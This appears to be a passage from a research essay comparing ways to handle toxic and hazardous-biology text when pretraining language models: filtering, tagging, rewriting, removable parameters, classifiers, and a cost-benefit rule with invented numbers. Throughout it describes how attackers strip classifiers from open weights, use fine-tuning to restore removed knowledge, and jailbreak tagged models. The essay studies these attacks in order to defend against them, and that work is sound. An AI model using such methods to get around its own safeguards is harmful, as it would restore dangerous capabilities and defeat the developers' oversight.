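Filtering a model's training data could make the classifier that guards it more expensive. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a linear probe that screens conversations using Claude Sonnet 4's own activations. When every system was set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary chats, the probe was nearly as robust as small separate classifiers. Combining the two improved robustness and reduced cost. But a probe can only use distinctions that the guarded model represents. Rathi and Radford's small token-filtered models had trouble separating neurology from infectious disease, and a model without dangerous virology might have the same trouble telling risky experiments from routine ones. The developer may then have to rely on a separate classifier that has learned the difference.

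None of this protects an open-weight model, because the classifier is a separate program. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* points out that someone who has the weights can simply remove the classifier.

### Rewriting the flagged text

An open-weight developer who wants the model to recognize danger has to teach it through the training text. One way is to replace a harmful passage with an explanation of the harm. Maini and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, rewrite flagged web pages in 12 formats, including podcasts and classroom lectures. They told it to give context before any sensitive idea, explain why the material was sensitive, and make each sentence safe on its own. The last instruction is sensible because a model may later repeat a sentence without its context.

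Maini and colleagues wanted the rewritten text to keep the original's information, such as the facts of a lynching. In dangerous biology the information itself is the problem, so the rewriter would have to leave much of it out. A paper on how a virus spreads might become "Scientists altered a virus to study how it spreads, and others objected that the same methods could start an outbreak."

A model could learn from sentences like this what the topic is and why a request to make a virus more contagious is suspicious. It could also learn something about how dangerous work differs from routine work if the rewriter described the warning signs in general terms. It would not learn to tell a working procedure from a broken one, because that depends on the missing details.

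Rewriting is less promising for toxic language, since Wang and colleagues' results suggest that models learn to recognize it by reading the toxic sentences themselves. A parent's gentle explanation of racism contains little of the language that a moderator has to catch. Rewriting may still help with refusal, since Maini and colleagues found in their experiments that adding rewritten text lowered compliance with harmful requests.

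The rewriting model also has to identify which details are dangerous. This is a hard judgment for an 8-billion-parameter model, and a mistake can leave a usable step in an otherwise responsible article. If the classifier misses a page, it enters the training data unchanged. Maini and colleagues tested refusals and general ability, but they didn't test whether rewriting keeps hazardous biology out of a model. Until someone tests this, a developer should assume that some hazardous biology gets through.

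Rewriting takes a moderate amount of computing. Maini and colleagues generated over 100 billion tokens, which took at least 1.6 × 10²¹ operations, at about two operations per parameter for each token. That is about a quarter of what it takes to pretrain a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 600 billion tokens. The share would be much smaller if the model being pretrained were larger.

### Knowledge in removable parameters

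A developer can also train on the original text but control where the model stores what it learns. Training calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the model's prediction error, and uses these values, called gradients, to update the parameters. Gradient routing blocks some of these updates depending on the text, so that text about one subject mostly changes a small set of parameters, which the developer can delete later.

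In an early test, *Gradient Routing* (2024) applied this to a model with 0.7 billion parameters. The researchers chose 20 tokens, including "virus", "vaccine" and "COVID", and directed what the model learned from them to a small group of neurons. They then removed the neurons and retrained the model on some virology text. Its loss was still 0.182 higher than before on text about hazardous biology, and 0.032 higher on general web text. The removed neurons had therefore held knowledge well beyond the 20 listed words.

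Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version. They divide the parameters into a removable part and a permanent part, and treat each piece of text according to its label:

| Training text | Parameters that make the prediction | Parameters that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled as the sensitive subject | All | Removable part only |
| Confidently labeled as something else | Permanent part only | Permanent part only |
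| Everything else | All | All |

The first rule keeps labeled sensitive text from changing the permanent parameters. The second trains the permanent parameters to work without the removable ones. After training, the developer keeps the complete model for trusted users and releases a copy with the removable parameters set to zero.

Shilov and colleagues tested this by removing biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. In each layer, the removable part consisted of one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons. They compared the result with two filters, one that removed articles classified as biology and a stricter one that also removed articles classified as medicine, chemistry, or earth and environment.

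The results are expressed as a compute penalty. A penalty of 95% means an ordinary model could predict the same text equally well with 95% less training compute. A negative penalty means the model did better than the ordinary one.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for biology | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Stricter filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
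| Removable parameters, after removal | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The new method removed the most biology knowledge. It damaged knowledge of neighboring sciences less than the stricter filter did, but far more than the simple one. The filtered models did better on general knowledge because the training time saved by filtering was used for other articles.

The removal also withstood fine-tuning about as well as filtering did. An attacker needed 92 million tokens of biology text to bring the reduced model up to the level of an ordinary model, the same as after the stricter filter. That is about two thirds as much biology text as the original corpus contained (about 137 million tokens). The attacker needed 85 million tokens after the simple filter and 13 million after RMU, the unlearning method that Rathi and Radford also used as a baseline. However, when Shilov and colleagues compared models with equal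 general knowledge, the reduced model at first relearned biology faster than the model with the simple filter.

This method tolerates missed labels, which is the best argument for using it instead of filtering. Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, treated Spanish as the subject to remove, and left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabeled. After they deleted the removable part of the model, the 144 million unlabeled Spanish tokens had taught the rest only as much Spanish as 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of that number, would teach an ordinary model. A filter that missed the same text would have let the model learn from all of it. Once the removable part has become good at Spanish, unlabeled Spanish text apparently changes that part more than the rest. But Spanish is much easier to tell from English than dangerous virology is from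 ordinary virology, so with a real corpus, more of the unwanted knowledge would probably end up in the rest of the model.

With the settings in the table, the complete model's compute penalty on biology was 85% even before removal, so a trusted biologist would get a model that had barely learned the subject. When Shilov and colleagues let biology text change more of the shared parameters, the penalty before removal fell to 30%. The penalty after removal was then 88%, so removal was less thorough than either filter. Pretraining a second model on all the data would serve the biologist better but require a second pretraining run.

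Roland and colleagues face the same trade-off with their separate modules for each subject. Text on a sensitive subject always changes that subject's module, and the developer sets how often it also changes the shared weights. The researchers tested settings from never to always on a collection of children's stories. When the text never changed the shared weights, the model with a subject's module active performed on that subject as well as an ordinary model does after 88% of its training. When the text always changed them, the model did slightly better than the fully trained ordinary model, but deleting the module gave almost no protection. Fine-tuning on the missing subject brought performance back to the level an ordinary model reaches after 97% of its training, compared with 78% when the shared weights never changed. For their experiments with virology and other real subjects, the researchers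 let the text change the shared weights half the time.

With half of the training labels missing, Roland and colleagues' model kept less knowledge of the removed subjects than a filtered model did. Its performance on those subjects matched that of an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% for the filtered model. This result, on more realistic text, supports the finding about missed labels, though the model still kept a lot of the knowledge.

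One run of this kind took the same compute as ordinary pretraining, while training a separate filtered model for each of the five tested combinations of subjects took five runs. A simpler method is to pretrain a filtered model and then train a small add-on, called an adapter, for each sensitive subject. This did about as well when only one subject was active, but the adapters interfered with one another when several were. A company with a single sensitive subject might therefore not need anything more elaborate. O'Brien proposed something similar in his reply to Wei, with a filtered model for more than 99% of users and a further-trained version for registered biologists.

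These methods still need testing on a finished assistant. Roland and colleagues don't know whether instruction training or reinforcement learning would preserve the separation. They measured how well the models predict text, not whether the models could help someone in a laboratory. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) describes larger runs, with 8 billion parameters in reinforcement learning and 32 billion in fine-tuning, but it targeted unwanted behavior, not hazardous knowledge from pretraining. Anthropic has not used the modules in any production model and isn't sure it ever will.

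The company also has to guard the removable module, because anyone who obtains it can restore the knowledge. The released model should recognize dangerous requests about as well as a filtered one. A company that hosts both versions could have the complete model screen requests for the reduced one. This would bring back the fine distinctions without exposing the knowledge to the public, but someone who downloads only the reduced model would not get that screening.

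### Refusing from vocabulary alone

A developer who wants the released model itself to refuse requests can have it recognize only the subject. The developer removes the subject's tokens from the training text and then teaches the model to refuse questions about it, as Rathi and Radford did with medicine. Ordinary questions are enough for the refusal training, so the developer wouldn't need hazardous text at this stage either. The main effort is labeling individual tokens accurately across the corpus.

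This adds little protection when the model can't produce hazardous information on its own. It could help more when a user pastes such information into the prompt. Rathi and Radford didn't test that case, and explanations in the pasted text might make the terms familiar enough for the model to answer.

If the refusals depend on vocabulary, a company hosting the model could get much the same effect by screening requests against a word list, which it could correct in minutes. Trained refusals, unlike a word list, are part of an open-weight model, but further training can remove them. Neither method would stop a request phrased in everyday words.

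### The options compared

The column below on who holds the knowledge matters most for an open-weight release, because people who download the model can remove the other safeguards.

| Approach | What the developer trains | Who holds the hazardous knowledge | Recognition | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging | One model on all the text, with tags | Anyone who has the model | Potentially all four kinds, with few direct tests | Scoring the text | Jailbreaks or light fine-tuning |
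| Filtering | One model on unflagged text | Nobody, apart from what the filter misses | Topic, with weaker distinctions inside the subject | Lost knowledge of neighboring subjects | Fine-tuning on suitable text, or information in the prompt |
| Filtered model with a separate classifier | A filtered model and a private classifier | The company | Topic, much harmful intent, and dangerous versus routine work | False alarms and a second system to run | New jailbreaks or gaps in coverage; no protection for open weights |
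| Rewriting | One model on explanations of the harm | Nobody, if the rewriter removes every dangerous detail | Topic and intent, and perhaps some distinctions inside the subject | Generating the new text | Details that survive rewriting, or pages that the classifier misses |
| Removable parameters | One model with a part that the developer can delete | The company and its trusted users | Potentially all four kinds in the complete model; similar to filtering in the released one | A weaker complete model or less thorough removal | Leaks into the shared weights, theft of the removable part, or fine-tuning |
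| Refusal from vocabulary | A token-filtered model, then refusals | Nobody, apart from what the filter misses | Topic only | Labeling tokens, and refusing harmless questions | Everyday wording, or fine-tuning |

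## Choosing between tagging and filtering for toxic language and for dangerous biology

A simple rule can guide the choice among these options. Keep the flagged text and tag it when

V > ΔP × H

V is the value of the better recognition and steerability from keeping the text, ΔP is the added chance of misuse, and H is the harm that the misuse would do. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, likewise recommend weighing the added risk of an open-weight release against its added benefit.

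All three terms compare the tagged model with the best filtered alternative, including any separate classifier, because that is what the developer would otherwise release.

Two of the tests described earlier help estimate V. The first uses matched sets of harmful requests and harmless look-alikes to measure how many more requests the tagged model judges correctly than the filtered model. The second gives both models the same post-training and compares them at an equal loss of general ability to see which responds better to correction. The developer must then judge how much each mistake matters, which no test can determine. V should also include the value of harmless text that the filter would delete by mistake, such as routine virology or writing about transgender people.

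ΔP is harder to measure. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) breaks risk down into how often people attempt an attack, the chance that they complete each step, and the damage if they succeed. Experts estimate how evidence such as a benchmark score should change each factor. Its baseline is an attacker who makes little or no use of AI. For choosing between tagging and filtering, the baseline should be an attacker who has the filtered model, a search engine and every other model available for download. Fine-tuning attacks show how quickly the filtered model catches up with the tagged one, and trials with volunteers can show whether the difference helps anyone do the work.

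Experiments on language models don't measure H, so the developer has to estimate it from other evidence, such as the harm caused by past epidemics or complaints from people who have received abuse.

### Two cases with invented numbers

All the numbers in these cases are invented.

In the first case, a company runs an assistant on its own computers and has to choose between tagging and filtering toxic language. Each year, the assistant has to judge whether something is abusive in a million conversations. The tagged model makes 20,000 fewer mistakes than the filtered one, and each mistake costs $5. After the same post-training, it also gives 5,000 fewer toxic replies to people who didn't want them, and each of those costs $10. V is therefore $150,000.

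Ten thousand people a year try to make the assistant write abuse. They succeed 30% of the time with the tagged model and 25% of the time with the filtered one, which can still form insults from ordinary words. When misuse is this common, ΔP counts the extra incidents, here 500 a year. These people could have written the abuse themselves, so each extra incident adds only $20 of harm, or $10,000 a year. The company should keep the text and tag it.

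In the second case, a developer is about to release an open-weight model and must decide whether to tag or filter hazardous biology text. Tagging would let the model handle a million more biology requests correctly over its useful life, each worth $2, so V is $2 million. Twenty groups will try to use the model to build a biological weapon. Each has a 0.10% chance of success with the filtered model and a 0.11% chance with the tagged one, so tagging raises the chance that at least one succeeds by about 0.2 percentage points. If one success would do $10 billion of harm, the expected cost of tagging is $20 million, which is ten times V, so the developer should filter.

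The table changes one input at a time:

| Case | Change | Value of keeping | Cost of added misuse | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic language, hosted | None | $150,000 | $10,000 | Tag |
| | Open-weight release, with ten times as many attempts | $150,000 | $100,000 | Tag |
| | A separate classifier corrects 98% of ordinary mistakes and stops half of deliberate attempts | $3,000 | $5,000 | Filter |
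| | Each incident does $400 of harm | $150,000 | $200,000 | Filter |
| Biology, open-weight | None | $2 million | $20 million | Filter |
| | Hosted, with safeguards that stop 95% of the added misuse | $2 million | $1 million | Tag |
| | A separate classifier that comes with the weights | $2 million | $20 million | Filter |
| | A success does $500 million of harm | $2 million | $1 million | Tag |

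For toxic language, filtering becomes the better choice when an incident does more than $300 of harm, which organized harassment might do but a rude poem would not. A good classifier can also make filtering better, but only if it is much better at correcting ordinary mistakes than at stopping attackers. If it reduced ordinary mistakes and successful attacks by the same proportion, tagging would still be better, although so little money would be at stake that the choice would hardly matter.

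For biology, tagging becomes the better choice if the model is hosted and the company's safeguards stop more than 90% of the added misuse. But those safeguards might also do much of the recognition, and if that reduced V to less than $1 million, filtering would be better again. Releasing a classifier with open weights doesn't affect the choice, because an attacker can delete it.

The second case also depends on what else an attacker can download. If 19 of the 20 groups would use another, equally capable unfiltered model anyway, the expected cost falls to $1 million and the rule favors keeping the text. Reflection AI made this marginal-risk argument for Beam. It is sound for a single release, but Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up to a substantial one over many releases. The argument is also somewhat circular, because if every developer points to the others'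 unfiltered models, nobody filters, even if filtering would be worthwhile if they all did it.

### How uncertain the added risk is

In the biology case, the choice between tagging and filtering reverses if the added chance of success is a tenth of the invented figure, and nobody can estimate that chance to within a factor of ten.

The security risk of keeping dangerous biology text may be small. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads the research organization's work on AI and biotechnology, calls getting information out of a model one small step on a long pathway. An attacker also has to obtain materials, build and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. But her team found that removing the safeguards from open-weight models was trivial and cheap.

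The most direct evidence comes from a randomized trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). For eight weeks, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks modeled on recovering a virus from genetic material, some with language models and some with only the internet. Overall success rates did not differ significantly between the two groups.

Hands-on skill may have been less of an obstacle than this result suggested. In one task, 56 people in the language-model group appeared to have chosen the right pieces of DNA, but only 12 made the right product. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked the laboratory notebooks and found that many of the 56 had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right pieces and the right method, so the success rate at the bench could have been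 as high as 41%, instead of 21%. Rodriguez and colleagues attribute some of the failures to bad advice from the models, and report that 2026 models no longer make the same mistakes. A developer who relied on the original trial would probably underestimate how much a current model helps.

Choosing pieces of DNA is ordinary molecular biology, and a filter aimed at weapons-related text would probably leave that knowledge in place. A filtered model might therefore give the same good advice, so the advice doesn't show that keeping flagged text adds more risk than the trial suggested. To measure ΔP, a trial would have to give one group the tagged model and another the filtered one.

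Models help more with work at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a test of 57 novices on eight sets of such tasks. According to a review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), novices with a language model were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The review adds that people with some university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Trials on novices could therefore miss the attackers who matter most.

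Fine-tuning attacks can also give a misleading measure of tamper resistance. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes an experiment that rescaled some weights in two of the *Deep Ignorance* models without changing how the models behaved. After the same short attack, one rescaling left the filtered model 8.7 percentage points more accurate on hazardous biology than it was without rescaling. Another left the unfiltered model 17.3 points less accurate, so a model that has hazardous knowledge can look resistant if the attack is badly chosen. Developers should therefore try several attacks and judge the model by the strongest.

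Few developers do this much testing. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released from 2025 through April 2026. One family met all four of the evaluation practices the paper proposes, and most met none.

### The two domains compared

| | Toxic language | Dangerous biology |
|---|---|---|
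| What recognition depends on | Noticing how ordinary words combine into abuse, which exposure improves | Very little knowledge to identify the topic, more to tell risky work from routine work, and a lot to judge whether a procedure would work |
| What the model adds for a misuser | Speed and volume, but no new ability | Possibly steps that they could not have worked out alone |
| How well filtering works | It reduces toxic output, but the model can still write abuse | It removes much of the targeted knowledge in controlled experiments, but had little visible effect in OpenAI's gpt-oss |
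| How much evidence exists | Several experiments on recognition and steering, mostly with small models and no tags | Good experiments on filtering and recovery, but almost nothing that compares tagging with filtering |

The first two rows matter most. Training on toxic language helps a model recognize it and gives someone who wants to misuse the model almost nothing. In biology, the knowledge that would most improve a model's judgment is also what an attacker wants.

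The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, supports treating the two domains differently. It finds that filtering seems to limit harmful capabilities more effectively when it covers a broad domain of knowledge than when it targets a narrower behavior. This fits O'Brien and colleagues' distinction between propensities and knowledge.

But the dangerous part of biology is narrow. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction but groups niche scientific topics with toxicity, as targets for which filtering has not built durable safeguards. Jerry Wei described the same trade-off at Anthropic, where narrow filters changed little and he expected an effective filter to make the models much less useful to scientists.

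A broader filter makes keeping the text look riskier by comparison, but the developer would also lose more of value by using it. That loss is acceptable for a general open-weight assistant that few biologists rely on. A company that sells a research tool to biologists would probably do better to keep the text, host the model and control who uses it.

### The best case for each side

The strongest argument for retention is that developers should judge the finished model, not the base model. A base model trained on toxic text writes more of it, but developers post-train chatbots before releasing them. Li and colleagues found that after preference training, a model trained on some 4chan data was much less toxic than one trained without it, with almost no loss of general ability. Maini and colleagues found that a model pretrained only on the safest text complied with more harmful requests after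 fine-tuning. If filtering doesn't stop a model from being abusive and makes it harder to align afterward, developers should keep the toxic text.

These results come from small, untagged models and could differ in a large one, which trains on so much text that it might learn about abuse even after heavy filtering. But the downside of keeping toxic language is small enough that modest evidence can justify it. The case for keeping dangerous biology is much weaker. It rests mainly on Lee and colleagues' finding that models with more hazardous knowledge tended to refuse more selectively, in a design that assumes the company keeps the weights.

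The first argument for removal is that a refusal has to work every time, while missing knowledge protects the model without further effort. O'Brien and colleagues add that a model's resistance to many kinds of tampering would be strong evidence that it lacks an ability. A company with that evidence could argue that its model cannot help with a weapon, which is more reassuring than arguing that it will refuse, even if the company never releases the weights. Filtering also takes little compute, since the classifier stage of their filter used about 0.83% as much as training the model.

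Rathi and Radford answer the main objection to removal, that a model can't refuse properly if it knows nothing about the topic. Their model learned refusals faster when medical tokens were removed. Filtering also worked better on larger models, which suggests that small experiments underestimate its effect.

The weakest point in the case for removal is that an attacker needs little training to restore the knowledge. In the *DETER* experiments by Glarou and Jaggi, undoing token filtering in a one-billion-parameter model took 0.23 million tokens, only about twice as many as undoing document filtering. More encouragingly for removal, the model with token filtering was still worse at answering medical questions than the one with document filtering after a much longer attack.

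Each side's best evidence comes from the domain where its advice is most plausible. Li and colleagues studied toxic language and O'Brien and colleagues studied dangerous biology, so their results do not show that a developer should keep weapons research or delete insults. The remaining disagreement is over dangerous biology in a hosted model, where both sides have reasonable arguments.

### Text that contains both abuse and instructions

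Some documents belong to both domains. An extremist manifesto might contain pages of racial abuse, a long account of the writer's grievances and instructions for making a weapon. Tagging the whole document keeps the instructions, while deleting it also removes the abuse and grievances that could help a model recognize similar writing.

The developer can split the text instead. This means scoring each passage twice, once for abuse and once for usable instructions, and treating it accordingly:

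- If the passage contains neither, keep it as it is.
- If it is abusive but contains no instructions, keep it and tag it.
- If it contains instructions, apply the rule to them separately, whether or not they are also abusive.

Instructions need their own calculation because they vary widely in how much they add to what is already public. Many history books explain how to make a petrol bomb, so deleting one more description protects hardly anyone. Deleting a method for making a virus spread more easily could protect far more people.

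Existing methods can do this. Korbak and colleagues put tags before individual sentences, which suits the abuse. The developer can replace the tokens in the instructions with a placeholder, as Rathi and Radford did with medical terms. Loss masking suits only the abuse, because it would leave the instructions in the model's input during training. Wang and colleagues found that a similar method improved recognition of abuse.

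Splitting a document is harder than judging it whole, because a phrase like "leave it to cool overnight" could come from a bomb manual or a cake recipe. Rathi and Radford's classifier therefore uses the text on both sides of each token. They also tried to label whole phrases, such as "insert the catheter", rather than only the medical word. Their token classifier still had a lower F1 score, which combines missed text and false alarms, than their document classifier (0.894 compared with 0.941).

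Even small amounts of text that a filter misses can matter. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from short phrases scattered through English documents. For the most dangerous instructions, it makes sense to delete the passage and plenty of the text around it, or the whole document if the steps are spread throughout it.

No published experiment appears to test this approach on extremist text. The approach would fail where the same sentence is both useful and dangerous. Casper and colleagues give the example of offensive hacking and defensive cybersecurity, which overlap so much that separating them may be impossible.

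### Signs of a wrong choice and what can still change

| Choice | Signs that it was wrong | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered toxic language | The model misses coded insults, or post-training reduces toxicity only by damaging general ability | Train further on toxic text, or add a classifier |
| Tagged toxic language | Abuse returns when the tag is absent or after harmless fine-tuning, or the model avoids harmless subjects that the classifier over-flagged | Use steering or preference training, and correct the labels before the next run |
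| Filtered biology too narrowly | The model does as well on hazardous questions as unfiltered models of similar ability | Add safeguards to a hosted model, and pretrain again with a broader filter |
| Filtered biology too broadly | Biologists get nonsensical answers, or the model refuses routine work | Train further on the missing text, or give trusted users a database |
| Tagged biology | Testers can extract working details, or a trial shows that the tagged model helps people more than a filtered one | Restrict access to a hosted model or replace it; almost nothing for open weights |

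Developers have many ways to correct toxicity after pretraining. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) sorts them into updating the weights, controlling which words the model chooses, and steering its internal activations. Developers can also label toxic text at this stage. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on 24,000 persuasive but toxic Reddit replies, with a prompt that openly requested a mean or harassing reply. Four of the five prompts tried made the model's later replies less harassing than a comparison method did. A developer who filtered out too much toxic text could therefore add some later with such a label.

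Hazardous knowledge is much easier to add to a model than to remove. O'Brien and colleagues tried to replace the facts with false ones by mixing deliberately false biology documents into the last stage of pretraining, but found no convincing benefit over filtering alone. The false documents often raised the filtered models' scores on hazardous questions.

A developer who filters should therefore save the deleted text along with its scores, to make it easy to add some of it back. Testing the filter on a smaller model first is also worthwhile. Casper and colleagues warn that a failure may appear only at the end of a long training run and force the developer to start again. A small model can't reveal every problem, because it may be too weak to learn the dangerous material even without a filter.

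A choice can also become wrong after release. Giving a filtered model a search tool makes the filter less useful, and a new open-weight competitor can reduce the added risk of keeping the text. Tse and colleagues recommend testing again whenever the training data, post-training, tools or type of release changes materially.

They also point out that a developer can publish a closed model's weights later but can't recall them once they are public. This favors hosting a model first when its biology risk is uncertain. They describe how the developer of GLM-5.3 let vetted security partners test the model, then gave wider access through an online service, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. A developer can still fix problems found while the model is hosted. Once the weights are public, a website can take down its copy. Bengio and colleagues say this is a significant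 barrier for casual misusers. However, a motivated attacker may already have another copy.
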